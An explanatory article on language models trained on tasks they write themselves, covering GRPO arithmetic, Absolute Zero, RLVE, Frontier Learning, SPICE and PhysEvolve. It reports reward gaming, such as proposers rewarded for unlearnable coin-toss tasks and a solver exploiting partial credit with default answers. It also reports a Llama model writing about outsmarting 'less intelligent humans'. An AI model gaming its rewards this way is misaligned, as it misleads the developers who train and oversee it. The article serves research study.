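# Self-generated training tasks in language model reinforcement learning: what keeps them informative and what lets them be gamed

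## How a language model is trained on tasks it writes itself

Self-generated training tasks are exercises that a language model writes for its own further training. Developers first train a model on a large body of existing text and then, in later stages, on narrower material that shapes how it answers. In those later stages, many developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a score for each attempt determines how its parameters change. People have usually written or collected these tasks. In a newer line of research, the model or a copy of it writes them, and the model is then trained on its attempts.

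### Prompts, attempts and rewards

Reinforcement learning on a language model starts from a prompt, such as a mathematics question. The model samples several attempts, which differ because it draws each token from a probability distribution. A scoring procedure gives each attempt a number, called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens of high-reward attempts slightly more probable and those of low-reward attempts slightly less, and the cycle repeats with the next batch of prompts. Nobody shows the model a worked solution, so it can only learn from its own attempts.

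In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older method, the reward comes from a second neural network that developers train on people's choices between pairs of answers. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for a variant that replaces this network with a verification function, v(x, y). The function checks the answer y to a prompt x by a fixed rule. Training maximizes the expected value of v(x, y) minus a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, lists unit tests for code and exact answer matching for mathematics as typical checks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds proof checkers for formal logic and win or loss in games.

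A raw reward does not show whether an attempt was better than one should expect from this model on this question. An earlier algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains another network, typically about as large as the model, to estimate that expectation. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) dropped the extra network and used the model's other attempts at the same question as the yardstick. The result, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), is now the algorithm in most RLVR systems, according to the survey. For a group of G attempts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of attempt i is

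$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

and every token in the attempt receives that same value. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that GRPO often runs with many more samples per prompt than its relatives, since an attempt has value only relative to its peers. The DeepSeekMath experiments used 64 per question. They also scored attempts with a learned reward model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) states the form that goes with a verifier, where each reward is simply 1 or 0.

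Suppose the model answers one question eight times and the verifier accepts two of the answers. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.43, or about −0.58. Each of the rare successes is therefore weighted three times as heavily in the update as each of the more common failures. If six of the eight had passed, the advantages would be about +0.58 for a success and −1.73 for a failure. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every numerator is zero and the question contributes only the drift penalty to the update.

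### Why let the model write the tasks

RLVR doesn't need worked solutions, but it needs questions with answers that can be checked. DeepSeekMath used about 144,000 such questions to train a model with 7 billion parameters (7B). Some later methods don't need reference answers, for example because they treat the model's most common answer as correct. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) points out that these methods are still limited by the need for someone to curate good questions.

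*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds two longer-term reasons. The effort of building large, high-quality question sets may soon become unsustainable as models advance, and if models one day surpass people, they may learn little from tasks that people set. The second reason is openly hypothetical, but the demand for curated data is already substantial. The 7B systems that the paper compares with its own used between 2,000 and 484,000 curated items. The GRPO arithmetic suggests a more immediate reason too. As a model masters the questions in a fixed set, they drop out of the update one by one, whereas a task writer could in principle keep supplying questions of the right difficulty.

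The idea is older than language models. Zhao and colleagues trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in the early 2000s, in which one agent invents questions for another to answer. In *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (2017), Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues had an agent called Alice change the state of a maze or a simulated machine, and a second agent, Bob, had to undo or repeat the change. Alice's reward was proportional to Bob's time minus her own, with a floor at zero, so her best strategy was to find the simplest task that Bob could not yet do. OpenAI applied asymmetric self-play to robotic manipulation in 2021. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020), by Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, addressed the related problem of generating whole environments, such as mazes. A generator rewarded only for lowering the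 agent's score has an incentive to build mazes with unreachable goals. The paper instead rewards the generator for regret, the gap between a second agent's score and that of the agent in training, so the generator gets no reward for a maze that neither agent can solve.

### One turn of the loop

Absolute Zero (May 2025) applies this scheme to language models and short Python programs. Under different prompts, one model acts as both the proposer, which writes tasks, and the solver, which attempts them. The verifier, which determines whether an attempt earns reward, is a Python interpreter with a few lines of comparison code.

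Each turn begins with the model proposing a task, which is a triplet of a program p, an input i and an output o, where o = p(i). For two of the three kinds of task, the proposal prompt contains six earlier triplets from a growing store and an instruction to produce something different. The store began with a single program that returns its input unchanged, and the untrained model filled it from there. One program in the paper sorts a list of numbers, multiplies the smallest by the length of the list, the next by one less, and so on, and adds the results. For the list 1, 2, 2, 3, it returns 17.

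The proposer writes only p and i. An admission filter, the set of checks a task must pass before the solver trains on it, then runs the program. It rejects programs that crash, return nothing, use a forbidden module (such as those for random numbers or the clock), or give different outputs on two runs. If the program passes, the output Python returns becomes the reference answer. The proposer can therefore pose a question without having the answer. This is an instance of solve–verify asymmetry, because writing a program that computes an answer can be easier for a model than working out the answer without running the program.

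The solver then sees part of the triplet and has to supply the rest by reasoning in text, without running any code.

- In deduction it gets the program and the input and predicts the output. For the example, it has to arrive at 17.
- In abduction it gets the program and the output and looks for an input. The verifier runs the program on the solver's suggestion and accepts any input that gives the right output, because several inputs can share one. The list 1, 2, 2, 3 passes here, and so does a list that contains only the number 17, which takes far less thought to find.
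- In induction it writes the program. The proposer takes an existing program from the store and writes a set of new inputs (ten in the paper's example) and a short message about what the program does. The solver sees the message and half of the input–output pairs. The verifier also tests its program on the hidden half, so a program that merely lists the visible cases fails.

A correct answer earns the solver a reward of 1. A wrong answer in the right format costs 0.5 and a malformed one costs 1. For the proposer, failing the filter counts as malformed. If a proposal passes, its reward depends on the solver's pass rate, the share of attempts at the task that the verifier accepts. Zhao and colleagues estimate the rate s from eight sampled attempts and set

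$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A task gets no reward if the solver always or never solves it. Among the rest, the reward is highest for the hardest task that the solver still manages by skill or by luck, although Zhao and colleagues describe the rule as rewarding moderate difficulty most. With eight attempts, the reward is 0.875 for a task the solver gets right once, 0.5 for one it gets right four times, and 0.125 for one it gets right seven times.

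The last step updates the shared parameters for both roles at once. Zhao and colleagues use a variant of REINFORCE++ for this rather than GRPO. It compares each reward with the average for the same role and kind of task (six averages in all), rather than with other attempts at the same prompt. A right answer to an easy question can therefore still count as better than average, so the proposer's reward has to discourage easy questions. The run consists of 500 such updates, with no penalty for drifting away from the starting model.

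### What the first results showed

The tests were human-written problems of other kinds, from three coding benchmarks and six sets of mathematics problems. The table gives average scores in percent before and after training. The overall figure is the mean of the coding and mathematics averages.

| Starting model | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 |
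| Qwen2.5-3B-Coder | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 | 39.8 → 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 |

The gains in mathematics are surprising because the model trained only on puzzles about Python programs. Code-trained models from other groups gained an average of only 0.65 points in mathematics. Among the Qwen coder models, the overall gain grew with size, from 5.7 points at 3B to 13.2 at 14B. But three sizes from one family are weak evidence of a trend, and the 8B Llama model gained less than the 3B Qwen model.

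In the abstract of its NeurIPS version, *Absolute Zero* still claims that its method beats systems trained on tens of thousands of human-curated examples. Its 7B coder model scored 50.4, above the best earlier score of 48.6 from Open-Reasoner-Zero, which trained on 57,000 curated problems. But Open-Reasoner-Zero started from the plain Qwen2.5-7B model, and from that same model Absolute Zero reached 46.8, which is 1.8 points lower. Starting from Llama, it scored 19.2, against 20.5 for a system trained on 8,500 curated mathematics problems. The tables also give a single score per model, with no spread over repeated training runs, and some of the benchmarks are small. For example, the coder model's rise from 6.7 to 20.0 on the AIME 2024 competition amounts to four more problems out of thirty. The results do support the claim that a model can come close to the curated-data systems without anyone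 writing a question for it.

It is less clear how much training the proposer contributes to this. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, the 7B base model scored 45.4, which is 1.4 points lower than when they trained both. The score fell further when they removed the earlier examples from the proposer's prompt (43.8) or trained on deduction tasks alone (43.3). On this evidence, the variety of the tasks matters more than the proposer's reward, although these too are single scores from one model.

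In Chen and colleagues' loop, the proposer receives only a topic, such as algebra word problems. Arithmetic and algebra need no interpreter, because the solver earns reward when its answer matches the majority of its own answers. For coding, the proposer writes five unit tests along with each problem. Over three training runs with 3B Qwen2.5 models, accuracy rose from 0.791 to 0.948 on three-digit multiplication, from 0.440 to 0.600 on linear equations and from 0.320 to 0.391 on programming problems. A control that used a format reward reached 0.826 on multiplication and 0.553 on linear equations, so most of the improvement on linear equations may have come from learning to present answers properly rather than from better algebra.

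The Llama version of Absolute Zero also produced text that its developers had not expected. At step 132, while generating a deliberately convoluted function, the model wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The proposer is prompted to write hard puzzles in the style of an IQ test, which may explain the wording, but Zhao and colleagues still took it as a sign that such loops need human oversight.

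Whether gains like these continue over longer training depends on whether the reward still varies as the solver improves and whether it still measures the right thing. The solver changes with every update, and a proposer that doesn't adjust to it produces tasks so easy or so hard that all attempts score alike. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* names a single failure mode for RLVR, answers that pass the check without being correct, but it is considering training on questions with known answers. When the model also writes the questions, and in some designs the tests, the proposer can earn reward for tasks that don't improve the solver. Training can then end in collapse, a lasting fall in real performance or in the variety of tasks, often while the reward stays high.

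## When a task carries a learning signal, and why that signal fades

A task affects a GRPO update only if some of the solver's attempts pass and others fail. How often that happens depends on the pass rate. Let p be the probability that the current solver passes the task on one attempt, and let the reward r be 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The mean reward is then p. Because 1² = 1 and 0² = 0, the mean of r² is also p, so the variance of the reward is

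$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = E[r^2] - E[r]^2 = p - p^2 = p(1-p)$$

The variance, p(1 − p), peaks at 0.25 when the pass rate p is 0.5. It falls to 0.21 at 0.3 or 0.7, to 0.09 at 0.1 or 0.9, and to about 0.01 at 0.01 or 0.99. The same expression describes how fast training can raise the pass rate. If a single parameter θ sets the log-odds of success, so that θ = ln(p / (1 − p)), then the derivative of p with respect to θ is p(1 − p). A small step in θ therefore raises the pass rate about 25 times as much at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.99.

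### How often a group gives no signal

In a group of G independent attempts, all pass with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G. Either outcome leaves the group without a signal, and they cannot both happen, so the probabilities add:

$$P(\text{no signal}) = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

| Pass rate | 8 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |
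| 0.3 or 0.7 | 6% | 0.3% | below 0.1% |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 92% | 85% | 53% |

Larger groups help, but each extra attempt takes computing time, and no group size helps when p is exactly 0 or 1. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. With groups of eight, 44% of the problems would give no signal, and with groups of 64, 17% still would. When they instead drew groups of eight from the recorded attempts, they got 43%.

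A pool's average pass rate can hide this problem. If half the tasks have a pass rate of 0.99 and half have 0.01, the average is 0.5, which looks healthy, but 92% of groups of eight give no signal.

### How GRPO weights the remaining groups

If k of the G attempts pass, the standard deviation of the rewards is σ = √(k(G − k)) / G. Bay and Yearick prove that the GRPO update for the task is σ times a difference between two averages: the direction that makes the passing attempts more probable, minus the same direction for the failing ones. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the multiplier would be σ². (The proof assumes yes/no rewards and leaves out the penalty for drifting from the starting model.)

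Dividing by σ therefore gives lopsided groups relatively more weight. If four of eight attempts pass, the multiplier is 0.5 with the division and 0.25 without it. If only one passes, the multipliers are 0.33 and 0.11, respectively. The task with one pass gets 66% of the weight of the evenly split task under GRPO, but 44% without the division. The variant Dr. GRPO drops the division because its developers regard the extra weight on very easy and very hard questions as a bias.

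*Frontier Learning* (Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues, 2026) instead divides by the mean absolute deviation, which is 2(k/G)(1 − k/G) for yes/no rewards. The multiplier is then 0.5 for every mixed group, so a task with one pass in eight counts as much as a task with four.

Giving hard tasks extra weight can help. Bay and Yearick simulated 150 training steps on 6,000 tasks, representing each task by a single adjustable number rather than using a language model. The hardest quarter of the tasks reached a mean pass rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests another method that favors hard questions, training a 360-million-parameter language model on school mathematics problems. Throughout training, the model solved a larger share of the questions at least once with this method than with GRPO.

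### Why a fixed pool runs out

As successful training raises the solver's pass rates, fewer tasks in a fixed pool give a learning signal. If the pass rate on a task rises from 0.5 to 0.95, the chance that a group of eight attempts gives no signal rises from 0.8% to 66%. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, the share of groups without a signal climbed toward one as the tasks became easy.

An algorithm called DAPO discards these groups and samples more prompts until the batch is full. This keeps each update informative, but the solver has to make more attempts per update, about 3.5 times as many in the simulation. DAPO also doesn't add tasks to the pool, so it fails once the solver has mastered the whole pool.

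Training on a very small pool of prompts can fail from the start. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a GRPO run on 30 prompts that produced no learning. Each prompt would come up about 80 times during training, and eight refusals of a harmful request could all earn the full reward, leaving no reward differences for GRPO to learn from. The experimenters enlarged the set to 1,000 prompts.

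The hardest tasks in a pool may never become useful. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, sorted mathematics problems by the number of attempts a model needed for its first success, up to a limit of 256. They trained five models with 7B to 8B parameters. Ordinary RLVR lowered the share of test problems that the models solved at least once in 256 attempts by 0.5 percentage points on average. A second procedure gave the models a teacher's worked solutions to a few problems near or beyond their limit, then used reinforcement learning, and repeated the cycle three times. It raised the share by 9.8 points over the starting models. On problems beyond the models' limit, reinforcement learning alone had no successful attempt to build on. Easier intermediate tasks might provide one without a teacher, but a fixed pool may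 not contain them.

### Raising difficulty with the solver: RLVE

*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) replaced the fixed pool with 400 environments, which are programs that generate problems at an adjustable difficulty and score the answers. People wrote all 400. The team had tried using frontier language models, but found it hard to keep the quality high without human help. The experiments therefore test adaptive difficulty, but not whether a model can write good tasks.

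Each environment has an integer difficulty level, starting at 0. In the sorting environment, the length of the list is roughly 3 × 1.1^d at level d. Training then works as follows:

1. The program picks an environment at random, then a level at random from that environment's current range, and generates a problem.
2. The solver makes 16 attempts. The program records its accuracy on problems from the top level of the range.
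3. After at least 128 attempts at the top level, the program checks whether accuracy has reached 90%. If it has, the top level rises by one. The count then starts again in either case.
4. Once the range covers more than four levels, the lowest one drops out.

With 16 attempts per problem, a pass rate of 0.9 still produces a group with both passes and failures about 81% of the time, so a 90% threshold is not as late as it might seem. Many of the environments also give partial credit. In sorting, the reward for a list of the right length is the share of correctly placed numbers raised to the tenth power, so a list with nine of ten numbers in place earns 0.35. Because failed attempts can earn different rewards, the no-signal formula gives an upper limit on the probability that a group carries no signal.

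To test whether adapting the difficulty helps, Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base on sorting alone and on multiplication alone, comparing the adaptive rule with fixed ranges of levels 0–1, 0–20 and 0–100. In the 0–1 range, the share of prompts with differing rewards eventually fell to zero and learning stopped, even though the program could generate endless new problems. In the wider ranges, the share stayed above zero but well below that of the adaptive run. The 0–100 range is a weak baseline because at level 100 the formula gives a list of about 41,000 numbers. The 0–20 range is a fairer baseline because the test problems from the same environment covered the same levels, and the adaptive run still matched or beat it.

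The team also trained four models on 256 environments at once. After 400 steps, the top level ranged from 0 in some environments to 12 in others, so no single fixed range could have suited them all. Training with levels 0–20 in every environment gave consistently lower accuracy on 50 environments the models had not trained on.

Adding training environments also helped all four models that Zeng and colleagues tested. Accuracy on the same 50 unseen environments rose with each increase, from 1 environment to 4, 16 and 256. The single environment, multiplication, can already produce unlimited problems, so the improvement must come from variety rather than volume. Absolute Zero's results also suggest that task variety mattered more than training the proposer.

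The largest test started from ProRL-1.5B-v2, which its developers had already trained for over 20,000 GPU-hours on about 136,000 problems, until it stopped improving much. Training it for about 1,100 more GPU-hours on all 400 environments raised its average over six reasoning benchmarks by 3.37 percentage points, while 3,600 more GPU-hours on the original problems raised it by 0.49. The two runs differ in both the kinds of problem and the way difficulty adapts, so comparing them cannot show how much each contributed. In a second test, starting from a 1.5B model without earlier reinforcement learning on reasoning, RLVE beat training on 103,000 mathematics problems by about 2 points.

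### Searching for the edge of capability: Frontier Learning

RLVE needs someone to order each environment's problems by difficulty, which isn't possible for some generators. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, for example, a small grid with many boxes can be harder than a large grid with few. Faro and colleagues therefore treat every combination of a generator's settings as a level and search for the levels that are currently informative.

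Faro and colleagues have the solver attempt each problem eight times and compute the problem's "regret", which is 1 − s, where s is the share of attempts that pass. If none pass, the regret is zero. Absolute Zero rewards its proposer with the same quantity, but Faro and colleagues use it to choose levels, without training a proposer. Their program averages regret over the last 16 problems from each level and chooses levels with a high average more often, with a small bonus for those it has not chosen recently. It replaces 30% of its choices with random levels. It may also mutate a chosen level by changing one setting. It does this 40% of the time if the solver's pass rate on that level is between 0.05 and 0.95, 25% of the time if the rate is higher, and 2% of the time if it is lower.

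The clearest result comes from Dice, a task in which the model must give the exact probability of an outcome when several dice are rolled. Faro and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 500 steps with four random seeds and tested it on combinations of settings not used in training.

| Method | Accuracy on Dice (%) |
|---|---|
| Best method with a fixed set of levels | 33.3 ± 1.2 |
| Regret and random new levels, no mutation | 33.5 ± 1.8 |
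| Mutation, no regret or random new levels | 47.1 ± 10.8 |
| Regret and mutation, no random new levels | 62.5 ± 4.5 |
| Full method | 71.8 ± 6.2 |

The methods that added no new levels, by mutation or otherwise, stopped improving after about 100 to 200 steps. Random new levels alone added almost nothing, but small changes to levels near the solver's limit led to much harder levels that the solver could learn. The full method took 27.8 hours, compared with 18.7 for the fastest baseline, because the harder problems led to longer answers. But it had already reached 68.0% by 18.7 hours.

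The gains were smaller in three 200-step experiments with 4B models. The full method scored 50.9% against 44.7% for the next best on an arithmetic puzzle, 45.2% against 41.1% on Sokoban, and 34.7% against 31.0% on decimal arithmetic. With Olmo3-7B-Instruct and 500 steps, the full method scored 73.7% against 52.0% on finding the largest island in a grid. Each model was trained and tested on a single kind of task, so these results show better learning within a task rather than better reasoning in general. RLVE's comparison of 1 and 256 environments suggests that broader gains would need more varied environments.

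### Which pass rate to aim for

The formulas support a success rate of 0.5, because variance is highest there and a group is least likely to have no signal. *Teaching LLMs to Generate Challenging MILP Instances via Solver Feedback* (2026) describes R-Zero as a system that rewards its proposer for questions on which the solver's answers match its own majority answer about half the time.

The optimum is broad, however. *DRIFT* (2026) counts a problem as medium difficulty if at least 80% of its groups are mixed. With eight attempts, every pass rate from about 0.18 to 0.82 meets that condition. Aiming for 0.3 rather than 0.5 would leave about five more groups in every hundred unmixed, but the task would stay useful for longer. As the solver improves, the task's pass rate would rise through 0.5, where variance is highest. A task at 0.7 has the same variance as one at 0.3, but improvement moves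 it away from that point.

Other systems favor still harder tasks. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes Absolute Zero's 1 − s rule as a common reward for difficulty. Faro and colleagues chose the same quantity because it favors the hard edge of what the solver can do. But s is only an estimate of p, and a very hard task will often produce no pass at all and so no reward. With n attempts, the average reward for a task with true pass rate p is

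$$E[\text{reward}] = 1 - (1-p)^n - p$$

For n = 8, this average is about 0.29 at p = 0.05, 0.50 at p = 0.5 and 0.10 at p = 0.9. It peaks at about 0.65 when p is near 0.26. Over many tasks, the rule therefore favors moderately hard ones, much as Zhao and colleagues describe. The value of p at the peak depends on the number of attempts, and with 64 attempts it would fall to about 0.06.

There is little direct evidence on which target works best. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) replaced Absolute Zero's rule with 1 − 2|s − 0.5|, which peaks when the pass rate s is 0.5, and final validation accuracy fell by 2%. The paper concludes that R-Zero's gains probably come from other parts of its design. Accuracy may have fallen partly because Absolute Zero compares rewards across tasks rather than within a group, which weakens the GRPO argument for 0.5. But a 2% difference in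 one setting is too small to rule out either target.

Measurement error also limits how precisely a system can hit a target pass rate. The standard error of a pass rate from n attempts is √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 0.16 for p = 0.3 and n = 8. Such a task will appear to have a pass rate of 0.5 or more about one time in five, and the model will solve it at most once in eight attempts about one time in four. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take 84 attempts. Absolute Zero and *Explorer-Zero* (2026), a system for longer tasks, both use eight attempts to calculate the proposer's reward. RLVE and Frontier Learning can reduce the error by pooling 128 attempts across different problems from the same level. A proposer that writes each task from scratch can't do this, because its tasks aren't grouped into levels.

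Even an exact pass rate depends on both the task and the current solver. A steady value of 0.5 could mean that the tasks are getting harder as the solver improves, or that neither is changing. Nor does a pass rate of 0.5 show that there is anything to learn. Suppose a task asks the solver to guess a coin toss whose result only the verifier has. The pass rate is 0.5, the variance is as high as it can be, and 99.2% of groups of eight attempts contain both passes and failures, yet no reasoning can improve the guess. GRPO will still make the lucky attempts more probable. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that the rarest successes get the largest weight even when they come from chance. A single pass among eight attempts has an advantage of about +2.65. GRPO needs varying rewards to learn from a task, but a proposer rewarded only for the pass rate gets as much for the coin toss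 as for a useful problem of the same difficulty.

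## Why writing or checking a task can be easier than solving it

A useful training task has an answer that the solver could work out but often doesn't, and a verifier that can still tell right attempts from wrong ones. Predicting a coin toss is a poor task because no reasoning leads to the answer. A model that writes its own tasks can often grade its attempts even at tasks it fails to solve, because writing a question, checking an answer and finding an answer are separate computations, and finding the answer may take far more computation than the other two.

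The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, compares how hard tasks are to solve and to check. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but moments to check, while checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Checking can also be harder than solving. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years. Preparing an answer key or a good set of test cases can widen the gap between solving and checking by making checking fast.

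Wei derives a "verifier's law" from such cases, which states that the ease of training an AI system on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five conditions for verifiability: people agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result of a check closely matches the solution's quality, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are. As evidence, he notes that nearly all popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years meet the first four conditions and that AI systems have solved most of these benchmarks. But he also says that a benchmark without those properties would struggle to become popular, so the popular benchmarks include few cases that could contradict the law.

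### Programs that do what the model cannot do in words

Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers by hand is as hard as adding them, but one line of Python gives the sum. A model that can write that line can therefore set and grade additions it would get wrong in its own reasoning.

The same holds for longer procedures. Consider the question of how many subsets of a list add up to a given target. A dynamic program, which builds the answer to a large problem from a table of answers to smaller ones, needs four lines:

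```python
ways = [1] + [0] * target
for x in numbers:
    for s in range(target, x - 1, -1):
        ways[s] += ways[s - x]
```

The entry `ways[s]` holds the number of subsets found so far with the sum s. At the start there is only the empty subset, with a sum of 0. Adding a new number x to a subset with the sum s − x makes a subset with the sum s, so the program adds the entry for s − x to the entry for s. With the list 3, 4, 8, 10, 13 and the target 21, the table has one subset for each of the sums 0, 3, 4, 7, 8, 11, 12 and 15 after the first three numbers. Adding 10 to the subset with the sum 11 gives the first way of making 21 (3 + 8 + 10). Adding 13 to the subset with the sum 8 gives the second, so the answer is 2.

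A model can work through that much in words. But with 20 numbers that average about 25 and a target of 200, the same four lines perform about 3,500 additions. A solver that wrote out each addition with 99.9% accuracy would get them all right only about 3% of the time, while the interpreter runs the program in a fraction of a second. The proposer writes the program once, and a random number generator can then supply new lists indefinitely. *Learning to Build the Environment* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses this asymmetry as the design principle of a system called EvoEnv.

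### Answers that are hard to find and easy to check

The proposer still needs an algorithm for the counting question, but it can do without one by starting from the answer. In an example by Shi and colleagues, a program draws a few random numbers, records their sum as the target, adds other random numbers as distractors and shuffles the list. The solver has to find any numbers in the list that add up to the target.

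If the program draws 8 and 13 and hides them among 3, 4 and 10, it produces the same list and target, 21, as in the counting example. The verifier checks that the solver's numbers add up to 21 and that each appears in the list at least as many times as the solver uses it. It therefore also accepts 3, 8 and 10, a solution the program did not plant. Neither the proposer nor the verifier needs a method for finding subsets that sum to the target.

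But planting an answer doesn't make a question hard. The list of five has only 31 non-empty subsets, and two of them work. The example program uses eight numbers between 1 and 50 at its lowest difficulty and adds four at each further level. Longer lists have more subsets to search, but because the numbers stay small, many more of those subsets hit the target. With 20 numbers and a planted subset of six, whose average sum is 153, a rough calculation gives about 2,000 correct answers. A solver can add a few large numbers to get close to the target and then look for a pair that makes up the difference.

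The longer the list, the larger the numbers must be for the planted subset to likely be the only answer. With 20 numbers of up to a million, a question has on average less than one accidental solution.

### Information that the solver does not have

A proposer can also have information that the solver lacks. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gave the proposer passages from a collection of 20,000 documents. The proposer writes a question about a passage and takes the reference answer from the text. The solver, which is the same model with a different prompt, gets only the question.

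One passage gives the diameters of the Sun and the Moon and the distance from the Earth to the Sun. At step 50 of training, the proposer asked for the Moon's diameter. At step 480, it asked for the distance from a planet to a star as wide as the Sun, given that the planet's moon exactly covers the star and is 3,475 km wide and 374,000 km away. Two objects look equally large if width divided by distance is the same for both. The Sun is 1,391,000 km wide, so the star is 374,000 × 1,391,000 / 3,475 km away, or about 149.7 million km. The closest of the four options is 149.6 million km, which is the distance from the Earth to the Sun given in the passage.

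The solver either remembers the Moon's diameter or it doesn't. The question about the star also requires remembering a fact, the Sun's diameter, but the solver then has to reason from it to the answer, and it can get better at that with practice. The reward doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of question, especially when they are multiple choice. A solver that guesses among four options passes 25% of the time, and 90% of groups of eight guesses contain both passes and failures.

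Liu and colleagues raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eleven benchmarks from 35.8% to 44.9%. Their own runs of Absolute Zero and R-Zero from the same model reached 40.7% and 39.5%. Three other models with 3B to 8B parameters gained between 5.7 and 11.9 points. In a separate comparison, the 4B model reached 43.9% with documents and 40.7% without them, so self-play without outside information still produced more than half of the gain over the base model. The proposer's reward, which peaks when half of the solver's attempts pass, mattered about as much as the documents. Replacing it with Absolute Zero's rule lowered the final score from 44.9% to 40.7%. This supports a target pass rate near 50%, although each figure is a single score from one model.

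*PhysEvolve* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a physics simulator as the source of hidden information. Its model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, accepts video as well as text. As proposer, the model writes a program that describes a scene of rigid objects. The simulator runs the scene, then removes one or more objects and runs it again from the same starting conditions. The solver sees only a video of the first run. For example, it may have to say which wall to remove so that a ball lands in a pit. The runs with objects removed show the answer, but the solver must infer it from the video.

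After a single training run of 100 steps, accuracy on ContPhy, a benchmark with cloth, fluids, rope and soft bodies, rose from 20.0% to 44.4% on Goal-Pit questions and from 44.3% to 51.6% on questions about removing an object. A control without the hidden second simulation scored 21.1% and 43.4%, which suggests that this simulation was responsible for the gains. Overall gains were much smaller, at 2.5 points on ContPhy and 0.6 points on each of two other benchmarks. On one of those, CausalPhys, a simpler variant of the method did better (55.8% against 54.5%).

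That variant ran each scene once and gave partial credit for answers close to the correct value. On questions that asked for a prediction, the solver earned an average reward of 0.37 over 100 rounds with no exactly correct answers. On two other types of question, it earned 0.66 and 0.79 with exact accuracy below 7%. The model had learned to answer that objects started at rest, or to pick the middle of the available values. Partial credit rewarded these answers even though the simulator had the correct one in every case.

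In some tasks, the solver can get information it lacks by acting. In *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated*, Tang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B simulate both a user and the software tools that an agent in training can call. The simulator has access to what the user wants and which tools the task requires, while the agent has to find out through the conversation. Even an agent based on Qwen3-8B itself generally improved. However, the simulator also grades the conversation, so a correct reward depends on its judgment as well as on the information it has.

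### What a limited learner can extract

If the proposer has no outside documents, everything it writes comes from its weights, the prompt and some randomness. In classical information theory, a deterministic computation cannot add information to its input. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (*From Entropy to Epiplexity*, 2026) point out that by this standard the game-playing system AlphaZero learned almost nothing, because it started from simple rules and no human games. They propose instead to measure information relative to a learner with limited computing power. Computation can expose patterns that such a learner could not have found unaided.

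Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, apply this idea to models that write their own tasks. Let X be the training data, and let P range over all models that fit a parameter budget C and a budget T for computation at inference. The best model P* minimizes the bits needed to describe the model plus the bits needed to describe the data with the model's help:

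$$P^* = \arg\min_{P} \left\{ |P| + E\left[\log \frac{1}{P(X)}\right] \right\}$$

At this optimum, the first term, S = |P*|, measures the structure the learner has absorbed. Finzi and colleagues named S epiplexity. The second term, H, measures what still looks random to the learner. Repetitive text is low in both. A file of random passwords has low S and high H, while the source code of a complicated algorithm can have high S.

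Nobody can search through all possible models, so Liu, Qi and colleagues estimate S from a training run. For each token, they subtract the model's prediction loss after training from its loss when the token first appears in training, then add up the differences. Random passwords, whose loss never falls, and text that the model could already predict both score about zero.

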